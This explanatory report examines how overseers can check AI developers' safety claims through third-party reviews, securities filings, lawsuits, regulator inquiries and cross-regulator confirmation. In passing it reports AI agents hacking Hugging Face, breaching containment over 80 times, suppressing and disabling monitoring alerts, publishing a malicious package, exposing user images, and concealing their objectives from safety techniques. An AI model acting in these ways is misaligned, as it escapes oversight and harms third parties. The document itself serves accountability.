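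But METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, according to Brinsa, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

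How much readers have to rely on METR depends on the question. For the pace of improvement, METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can use this analysis to judge whether "about twice" is fair, though the scores for unreleased models still came from Anthropic.

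Readers are much less able to check METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and some of the evidence it used to weigh the alternatives is hidden. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That makes it hard for readers to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

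Even a heavily redacted report has some value. METR told readers where the missing evidence mattered and listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. An overseer therefore knows what to ask for, but wouldn't if a developer omitted something without saying so. METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. However, METR said much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

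Anthropic may be sincere in saying that it made the redactions to avoid helping every developer speed up, and such help could well be dangerous. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic from competitors. An overseer doesn't need to decide which motive was stronger, because neither is a good reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a tradeoff for getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

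Ajeya Cotra makes a broader case for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, before the November study came out. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that developers don't make standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly verify. Financial auditors can work confidentially because everyone knows the rules they apply. If AI evaluators base their verdicts on secret evidence, other researchers can't help work out what the rules should be.

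### Whether the reviewer can afford to offend the company

METR acknowledged this problem in the Frontier Risk Report, saying that its work depends on strong relationships with developers and that this affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

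Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. Gyges objects that:

- METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies
- the free tokens METR accepts are worth money
- METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands
- Anthropic could simply end the arrangement.

Gyges also traces some of METR's funding through two other organisations to investors in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

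The strongest objection is about power. METR lacks the authority of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators. Those supervisors represent the government, and a bank can't send them away. Anthropic also chose its own reviewer, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules, although METR, unlike those factories' auditors, isn't paid.

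The staffing objection is also fair. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the November study for eleven weeks. That may be enough to answer one well-defined question, but not to watch everything a large developer does.

Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement, though. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, when the company could have vetoed the review. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably not have written that. The more likely danger is that METR leaves out a marginal criticism or accepts a redaction it might have fought. An overseer can allow for this by weighing METR's criticisms heavily and reading less into its silence. For instance, if METR doesn't say which of two companies has weaker safeguards, that isn't evidence that their safeguards are equally good.

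### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how rigorous an audit is. At higher levels, auditors have more access and depend less on the developer's honesty.

At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They rely heavily on information from the company, so they have to assume it is broadly truthful. At AAL-2, they get more non-public information and also examine how the company is run. They can check more of the company's statements against each other, but an organised effort to deceive them could still succeed. At AAL-3, they check more deeply and over a more sustained period, and take much less on trust. AAL-4 is continuous verification, designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

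Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They think the two highest levels need technical methods and organisations that don't exist yet.

METR's reviews in March and May probably fit best at the first level, and its embedded team at Anthropic could reach the second. The November study was detailed, but METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic provided. The company could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. If Anthropic had given it false benchmark scores, METR might not have noticed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. But METR's estimate is an independent judgement of Anthropic's data, so METR can correct errors in the company's reasoning more reliably than errors in its records.

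An embedded evaluator could reduce this dependence without waiting for AAL-4. It could choose which employees to interview and take a random sample of logs directly from the company's systems instead of asking staff to supply them. For the 16-person survey, it could have read the five follow-up conversations in full.

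## What can public records show that the developer does not control?

METR's staff at Anthropic work mostly from the company's own records. Suppliers, courts, government agencies and victims of hacking also keep records about AI companies, and developers write some public documents under rules that penalize false statements. Few of these records were made to answer questions about AI safety, so even a reliable one may have little relevance to the claim an overseer wants to check.

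| Record | Who makes it | What a false entry costs its author | How the developer can shape it | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's securities filing | The developer, with its lawyers and banks | Investors' lawsuits, possibly prosecution | Writes it | Finances, contracts, known incidents and investigations |
| Supplier's securities filing | A company that sells to the developer | The same | Only through secrecy terms in the contract | Spending and computing capacity |
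| Court complaint | The developer's opponent | Court sanctions if it has no basis | Can only contest it | Little by itself, but it shows which documents to ask for |
| Official inquiry | A government agency | Embarrassment, or defeat in court | Decides how fully to answer | Whether the developer had grounds for a statement |
| Victim's incident report | The organisation attacked | Customers' trust | Very little | What happened and when |
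| Whistleblower's disclosure | An employee | Job and reputation | Through secrecy agreements and fear of dismissal | Omissions, and what managers knew |
| Archived web page | An outside archive | Its reputation | Can change the live page but not the saved copy | What the developer promised on a given date |
| Satellite images and permits | Imaging firms, builders and local agencies | Fines for a false permit application | May supply the figures in the application | Power supply and, roughly, the number of chips |

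### The same sentence in a filing and a blog post

In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company must make before it first sells shares to the public. The cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so an overseer shouldn't assume the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has verified the filing.

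A filing is more reliable than a blog post mainly because, once it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue the company over a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares may also be liable unless they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to check. The October version was still preliminary, so this liability didn't yet apply to it, though lying to the SEC is a crime at any stage.

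Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer claims its test machines have no internet access. If the claim is true, the developer will make it with probability 0.95, whether in a blog post or a filing. If the developer knows the claim is false, it will still make it with probability 0.5 in a blog post but only 0.1 in a filing. An overseer who starts at even odds should be 66% confident in the claim if it appears in a blog post and 90% confident if it appears in a filing.

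That calculation assumes the developer knows the truth. A developer that hasn't noticed the open connection will make the statement with probability 0.95 in both the blog post and the filing. If developers are unaware of half of such faults, the overseer's confidence should be 57% after the blog post and 64% after the filing. The threat of a lawsuit discourages lies, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes like the one Anthropic made about internet access in its hacking tests.

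Filings, unlike system cards, give a company more reason to warn than to reassure, because investors sue over risks that it left out and rarely over risks that it exaggerated. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's lawyers would probably have wanted such a warning whether the danger was large or small, so it is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

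Specific statements about the present deserve more weight. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that the filing also disclosed a federal inquiry and models that had escaped from tests.

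An overseer should watch for the word "could" in these sections. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Google's parent company had misled them by describing a risk as hypothetical after it had happened. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a warning that models "could" escape their controls as evidence that none has.

The filing's main weakness is that it may omit faults that endanger the public without threatening revenue, because companies only have to tell investors what matters to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

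Filings can also become public late. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, but the public couldn't read the document until 26 October, after other sources had already revealed the summer's hacking incidents. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some time after a review ends, and an overseer can use those letters to see what the company added only because officials asked.

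### Checking a claim about computing capacity

Computing capacity matters to an overseer because the main duties California places on developers depend on how much computing they used for training, and because more computing is one explanation for faster progress. Outsiders can't see the internal figures that METR used at Anthropic, but they can make a rougher check.

A supplier's filings can show how much a developer spends on computing. Hawkins (2026) reports that a SpaceX filing put Anthropic's payments for the Colossus data centres in Memphis at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Anthropic didn't write the filing, and although SpaceX had a motive to impress investors, inventing a contract would have exposed it to lawsuits. Assuming one chip rents for between $2 and $4 an hour, the money would pay for roughly 430,000 to 860,000 chips. That range is wide, but it is enough to detect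 a gross understatement. If Anthropic said it was renting only 50,000 chips there, for example, it would be paying about $34 an hour for each, far above the assumed rate.

Epoch AI, the research group that tested o3, estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and other public documents. AI chips give off so much heat that much of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, visible from above. Analysts can count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power the chips can use. They can also estimate the power from permits for generators and grid connections.

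Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer claims to have 500,000 chips at one site. An overseer uses the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 600 megawatts, give or take 30%. Each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, give or take 15%. Dividing the site's power by the power per chip gives about 430,000 chips. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine to about 34% (the square root of 0.30² + 0.15²). The range is then roughly 285,000 to 570,000 chips, which is consistent with the developer's claim.

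The permits then show a power supply of 550 megawatts, give or take 10%. That is enough for about 390,000 chips, with a range of 320,000 to 465,000, so the developer's claim no longer fits the estimate. The developer could be exaggerating, or part of the power supply could be under a permit the overseer hasn't found. The chips might also need only 1.1 kilowatts each, which would make 550 megawatts exactly enough for the number claimed. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because a wrong figure for power per chip would distort both in the same direction. The overseer should ask the developer which chips it installed before accusing it of exaggerating.

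For some decisions this margin of error hardly matters. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 35% of that, a site in the permit range would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 7 to 10 days. An overseer could be confident that the developer was able to cross the threshold, but not that it had. Images can't show whether a building is full of chips, who is renting them, or whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

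### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Newspapers quickly repeated the state's claims, but a complaint gives only one side's account. The California Attorney General pleaded the facts "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but isn't swearing to them from direct knowledge. Lawyers who file a claim with no basis risk sanctions, but they normally can't be sued for defamation over what they put in it, and they have an incentive to choose the most damaging facts.

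| Point | Evidence available to the public | Finding by a court |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and METR's reading of the transcripts | None, but OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The Attorney General's account of what OpenAI told the office | None |
| OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading | OpenAI's assurances, compared with its later history of the failures | None |
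| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | The Attorney General's description of OpenAI's answers | None |

The figure of 80 is probably the most useful part of the complaint because it is an admission, although the public has it second-hand. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same thing, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents. But the figures may count different things, since a company could reasonably include a failed escape in one list and leave it out of another. An overseer could settle this with a dated list of the incidents and the definition behind each figure.

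The charge of obstruction is harder to judge. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Boone reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. OpenAI has a partial defence because the state sued 47 days after serving a subpoena on 30 September, and large companies often take months to produce documents. But OpenAI evidently knew of more than 80 incidents by then, and listing them shouldn't take months.

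The penalties may not deter OpenAI much. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. Counting every misled customer as a violation could make the total enormous. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for court orders, which might matter more.

If the case continues, the two sides will exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, which would give an overseer much better evidence than the complaint. A settlement could end the case without any finding. Many companies, unlike Volkswagen, settle without admitting anything.

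### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the agency had not described any specific conduct it was examining. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. These details come from one unnamed person, while the evidence for the inquiry itself is the agency's confirmation and Anthropic's filing.

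An open inquiry is very weak evidence against a company. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), the FTC began this inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the inquiry covers several companies. It would probably look the same from outside whether or not a particular company had misled anyone.

The legal tests could still make the inquiry valuable. As Brinsa explains, a company deceives consumers if a material statement or omission is likely to mislead someone acting reasonably. The company also needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it. A developer could therefore break the rule by making a claim without that basis, even if the claim turned out to be true. Whether a risk report counts as a statement to consumers is an open question. A sales presentation promising that agents run in "isolated" environments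 would be easier to challenge.

The FTC also plans to ask METR for information, which may give the agency material that developers redacted from METR's reports. The agency keeps documents it obtains through such demands confidential, and outsiders may learn what it found only if it sues or settles.

### Victims' reports and saved pages

The victim of an attack can often check the attacker's account. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said its attackers had accessed five customer datasets. Xinhua reports both statements, and both may be true, since OpenAI presumably meant its own customers. An overseer with only OpenAI's statement could easily have concluded that no company's customers were affected. Victims have their own reasons to play down an attack, so Hugging Face's figure is more convincing as a minimum than as a complete count.

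Companies that were not the target of an incident may still have records of it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model published a malicious package on the public registry for the Python programming language, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Brinsa. The registry should have its own record of when the package went up and came down, which an overseer could request without going through Anthropic.

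Saved copies of web pages have a narrower use, proving what a developer had promised on a given date. Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February, and by 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A contract that refers only to "Anthropic's safety framework" might therefore mean any of several texts from a period of less than five months. Anthropic's changelog makes comparison easier, but the company decides which changes to describe. A copy from an independent archive lets an overseer compare the full texts, though it can't show whether the company kept its promises.

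### Months without an incident

METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating dangerous research, partly because the public had used the model for months without incident. This was reasonable because many capable people were using the model, some would have gained from automating such research, and automating a whole field of research would be hard to hide.

The same argument is much weaker for incidents the public is unlikely to hear about. Suppose an unsafe model would certainly have caused one incident in the period and a safe one would have caused none. A lack of reports then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 10 if the public had a 90% chance of hearing about the incident, but by only about 1.1 if the chance was 10%.

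The incidents of 2026 suggest that the chance of outsiders noticing an incident can be low. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the attacks on them. A count of known attacks also leaves out those that nobody has found. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users to public image-hosting sites, as unlisted links. Brinsa notes that some were still online when the news came out. Anyone with a link could have opened them, but outsiders had no reason to know they were there.

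Developers' own monitoring can also fail. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which the state cites in its suit, according to Boone. If a model can do this, a lack of alerts is poor evidence that it behaved well. By late September, after closer searches, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused real harm, and testers deliberately provoked some of them. Even so, there seem to have been few public reports before the summer because people had searched so little.

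Even with perfect detection, a few months of records can't rule out a rare catastrophe. If incidents occur at a steady rate and none happens in *n* months, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n* a month. Six months without a known incident therefore rule out only rates above about six a year. If the public hears of only one incident in four, that limit rises to about 24 a year. To support a claim that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in a thousand, an overseer would need about 3,000 years without one, with the models unchanged throughout.

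### Closed records and the people who can open them

Governments hold some of the most useful records and keep them secret. California receives developers' incident reports in confidence, though SB 53 requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2026 that the US administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models. An administration might refuse because the details would help attackers or because the tests are weak, so the refusal is little evidence of how good the tests are. But it limits what a developer can prove by saying that the government tested its model and raised no objection, because an overseer can't find out what the tests covered or what would have counted as a failure.

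Employees can sometimes fill such gaps if they feel safe enough to speak. OpenAI's exit terms had threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024, after they became public. Before then, an overseer would have been wrong to conclude from the small number of complaints that former employees had few concerns.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection doesn't cover leaks to journalists or staff in other jobs. California's older whistleblower law covers those staff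 when they report a suspected breach of the law to an agency, but a dangerous practice may be legal. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

An overseer should give a whistleblower's documents more weight than the whistleblower's opinions. The California Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. They know the company well, but this is a forecast, and other employees may disagree. A dated message warning managers that the isolation had failed would be far stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew.

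Anthropic's plan to sell shares could widen the protection for its staff. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, whatever their job. If a prospectus contained a false statement about safeguards, an engineer or an accountant who knew it was false could report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties.

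## When can one regulator rely on another's word?

A government that keeps a developer's filings secret may still answer another government's questions about them. For example, the European Commission might ask California whether a developer had reported an incident there. How far the Commission should rely on the reply depends on whether California is confirming a fact, sharing the results of its own test, or offering a decision for others to adopt.

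### Facts, tests and decisions

Regulators are reliable sources on their own records. If California confirmed that a developer had filed an incident report on 3 August, there would be little reason to doubt that the filing took place. But the confirmation would do little to show whether the report was accurate, because the developer wrote it. The Philippine central bank's denial in the Wirecard case was more useful because it concerned money crossing the border, not something Wirecard had filed.

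A regulator's own test provides as much evidence as any other outside test of the same quality. For example, a regulator elsewhere could use the Zero Energy results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) without building its own network, but it would still need to know which version AISI tested and under what conditions.

Adopting another regulator's decision adds no new evidence about the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator approves 95% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones. An overseer who was 50% confident that a product was safe should be 76% confident after the regulator approves it. If four other countries then approve the product automatically, the overseer's confidence should stay at 76%. An overseer who mistook the five approvals for five separate reviews would be more than 99% confident.

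A second regulator often checks part of the product and trusts the first regulator on the rest. Suppose it examines a fifth of the design and finds 80% of the faults in that part. A design with one dangerous fault would still get through 84% of the time, so the second approval multiplies the odds that the design is safe by at most about 1.2. The increase is even smaller if the manufacturer's description steers the reviewers away from the faulty part.

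### The Boeing 737 MAX

For the 737 MAX, Boeing put larger engines further forward on a 1960s design, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but American law lets it delegate much of that work to the manufacturer. Since 2009, Boeing had chosen which of its employees acted on the FAA's behalf. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans at first, and almost nine in ten by November 2016.

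Boeing's MCAS could originally move the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, in response to a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

The FAA group that decides what training pilots need didn't know either. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed the low-speed change from that group. Unaware of the change, the group had removed MCAS from its report, and US airlines' manuals and training materials left it out. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

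The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the aircraft on 27 March 2017, less than three weeks after the FAA. Under an agreement in force since 2011, EASA concentrated on features that were new or subject to different European rules and relied on the FAA for the rest. The FAA relied on EASA in the same way for Airbus aircraft. This saved both agencies a lot of duplicate work. The FAA had an excellent record, but much of it dated from before Boeing selected the people who checked its designs for the FAA. EASA was relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing, so an omission by Boeing could get past both agencies.

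On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air MAX down repeatedly, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. In October 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported that information about MCAS was scattered across the certification documents and that nobody had presented it to the FAA as one complete system.

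EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself instead of letting the FAA do so on its behalf. It reviewed the flight controls well beyond MCAS and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft in September 2020. The FAA let the MAX return to service on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021 with some conditions of its own. The independent review therefore kept the aircraft out of European service for only ten weeks longer. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency would do more of its own reviews of American projects in future. EASA still relies on the FAA for much routine work, which is sensible because it could hardly certify every American part from scratch.

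### Inspecting the inspectors

The EU and the US now rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each side first spent years assessing the other's inspectors. An earlier agreement, signed in 1998, gave them three years to complete these assessments. They didn't finish, and the arrangement for drug factories never came into general use.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | An American law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rely on foreign inspections |
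| From May 2014 | FDA staff observe audits of European countries' inspectorates |
| March 2017 | The two sides revise the 1998 agreement |
| June 2017 | The European Commission confirms that the FDA can inspect to an equivalent standard |
| 1 November 2017 | The FDA begins to rely on inspectors from eight EU countries |
| 11 July 2019 | The FDA finishes recognising the inspectorates of all 28 member states |

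The FDA assessed each country separately, looking at its inspectors' legal powers, training and conflict-of-interest rules, and at how they carried out inspections. Once it had recognised the last country, European importers could stop retesting each batch of medicine made in the US.

The agreement lets each side still inspect a factory itself, and suspend its reliance on an inspectorate whose standards fall. It covers only inspections, not the approval of medicines, so the FDA can accept a French inspector's account of a factory and still reject the drug made there. EASA had accepted more from the FAA, including many judgements about whether the design was safe.

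Nobody has run an experiment to test whether the agreement keeps drugs as safe as duplicate inspections would. Still, the FDA had direct evidence of how the other side's inspectors worked, which is better than general confidence in a respected agency. The process took 21 years from the first agreement, even though the industry already had detailed rules for inspectors to apply.

### What AI regulators can share

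The UK and US AI institutes agreed to work together in April 2024. Later that year both tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and shared their findings. They ran different tests in some areas, so their results were partly independent. But both depended on the model versions that the developers supplied.

This cooperation needs the developers' consent, because AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Recently, the cooperation has depended on the White House too. The US government wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to Stan (2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) described this as the second time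 in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The US government then dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times (2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*), and in November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. A system card from September may lack a British test for diplomatic reasons, so the missing test is poor evidence about the model.

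An international network of AI institutes first met in November 2024. Its early joint exercises mainly compared testing methods. In one, several institutes tested a Meta model that anyone could download, so they had no confidential information to exchange. The UK and Canada went somewhat further in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises better information-sharing, with sensitive reports sent through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels. It commits the two countries only to "exploring" coordinated evaluations, and neither agrees to accept the other's conclusions.

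The European Commission used its new powers under the AI Act for the first time in late August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that it had asked some of the most advanced developers about security, monitoring and how much access they gave outside evaluators. Other regulators would like answers to the same questions.

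The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the EU AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions, some of which came from its panel of independent scientists. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, explain whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had since changed.

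The Commission had reached no finding by 6 December 2026. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could also drop a case without deciding whether the company's precautions were adequate, because the AI Act exempts research and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents.

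OpenAI's reply would be especially useful to California, which could compare it with the 80-odd losses of control cited in its lawsuit. If OpenAI gave the Commission a much shorter list, it may have given one regulator an incomplete answer, or the regulators may have defined an incident differently. A match would be weaker evidence that the lists were complete, because OpenAI wrote both.

The legal route for such a comparison is narrow. Article 78(5) of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU) if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. No publicly known arrangement with the UK, the US or California covers AI developers' files. Lawyers could also dispute whether AISI or California qualifies, because AISI tests models but doesn't regulate them, and California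 isn't a country.

The developer's consent would avoid much of this difficulty. Competition authorities reviewing the same merger often ask the companies to waive confidentiality so that the authorities can discuss the evidence with each other. An overseer could ask a developer for a similar waiver, limited to one claim and two named regulators. A developer might have a good reason to refuse, such as the risk of a leak, but refusing even to let the regulators compare lists of incidents would invite suspicion.

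The European Commission may eventually need less help. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would track its tests, which makes it harder for the company to learn what the testers are looking for. But the Commission also needs to be able to run good tests, and Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU aimed to have its expanded evaluation capacity working by 2027. Until then, the Commission will still be building up its testing. AISI has experienced testers, but they can't insist on access.

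### Two regulators with one source

Suppose AISI and the EU AI Office both tell an overseer that a developer has its models under control. Even though they are in different countries and answer to different governments, they may not be independent sources, because both may have read the same risk report. If so, the second opinion does little to protect against a mistake in the report, as the formula for repeated tests showed.

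Regulators may also have learned from the same outside experts. METR is a partner of AISI and receives funding from it. METR also has a paid contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and it belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and a consortium run by the US institute. It has staff working inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Nothing suggests that METR passes confidential material between them, and it is a sensible choice for each because few organisations have its experience. But if METR's method failed to detect some kind of dangerous behaviour, officials in London, Brussels and Sacramento might all miss it too.

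Anthropic's report included a miscounted staff survey, and METR's first review repeated the error. If a British official had read the review and a European official had read the report, they would have agreed with each other and both been wrong about the survey.

The Commission's regulation covers part of this problem. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares staff, management or resources with any developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It would presumably consider METR's free tokens and its work inside two developers. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to consider whether the expert has advised another government, which an overseer comparing two regulators needs to know.

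### A confirmation request

An overseer can find shared sources by asking each regulator how it knows what it knows. The request should follow the auditors' rules for external confirmation, and go to the office that holds the records. The overseer sends the same request to each regulator separately, in these steps:

1. Quote one claim from the safety document, with the model's name, version and date. Ask which version the regulator's evidence concerns.
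2. Ask for a list of the documents the regulator relied on, with each one's author and date. For each, ask whether the developer volunteered it, supplied it under a legal demand, or had no part in supplying it.
3. Ask what the regulator did itself, such as running a test, taking logs directly from the company's systems or interviewing staff. Ask who chose the test or the sample.
4. Ask for the name of every outside person or organisation that tested the model, advised on methods or drafted questions. Ask who paid them, and whether they worked for the developer or another regulator in the previous 12 months.
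5. Ask whether the regulator used the developer's test software, servers or briefing, and whether it had seen another regulator's conclusion before reaching its own.
6. Ask what the regulator concluded, what evidence pointed the other way, and what it didn't check.
7. Ask what the law or an agreement prevented it from answering, and whether the developer saw or changed the reply.
8. Trace every item in the replies back to whoever first observed the fact. Items with the same origin count as one source.

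Many of these questions are about where the evidence came from, so a regulator may be able to answer them without revealing what a secret document contains. If even the title is confidential, each regulator could calculate a hash, a short code that changes when the file does, from its own copy. Matching hashes would show that both have the same file, but the hashes could differ just because the developer put a different cover page on each copy.

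In this invented example, a developer claims that its test machines can't reach the internet, and two regulators both say that they are satisfied.

| Question | Regulator A | Regulator B | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The developer's network diagram, dated 4 March | The same diagram | There is one source, the developer |
| Outside experts | A laboratory that reviewed the diagram | The same laboratory, which advised on methods | The laboratory could have misled both |
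| Own work | None | Staff spent two days trying to reach the internet from a test machine | B has direct evidence |
| Not checked | Whether the diagram matched the machines | Machines at the developer's other site | Nobody tested the other site |

The overseer had assurances from two regulators, but their replies to its request show only one direct test, at one site. Regulator A's assurance adds almost nothing, because A would have given it even if someone had left a connection open after drawing the diagram. The overseer should now ask B, or someone else, to test the second site.

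Some regulators will refuse to reply, usually because of secrecy law rather than anything about the model. If a regulator gives a short conclusion without its sources, the overseer can rely on it for facts in the regulator's own records, such as the date of a filing. But the overseer should assume that any conclusion about the model's safety is based on information from the developer until it learns otherwise.

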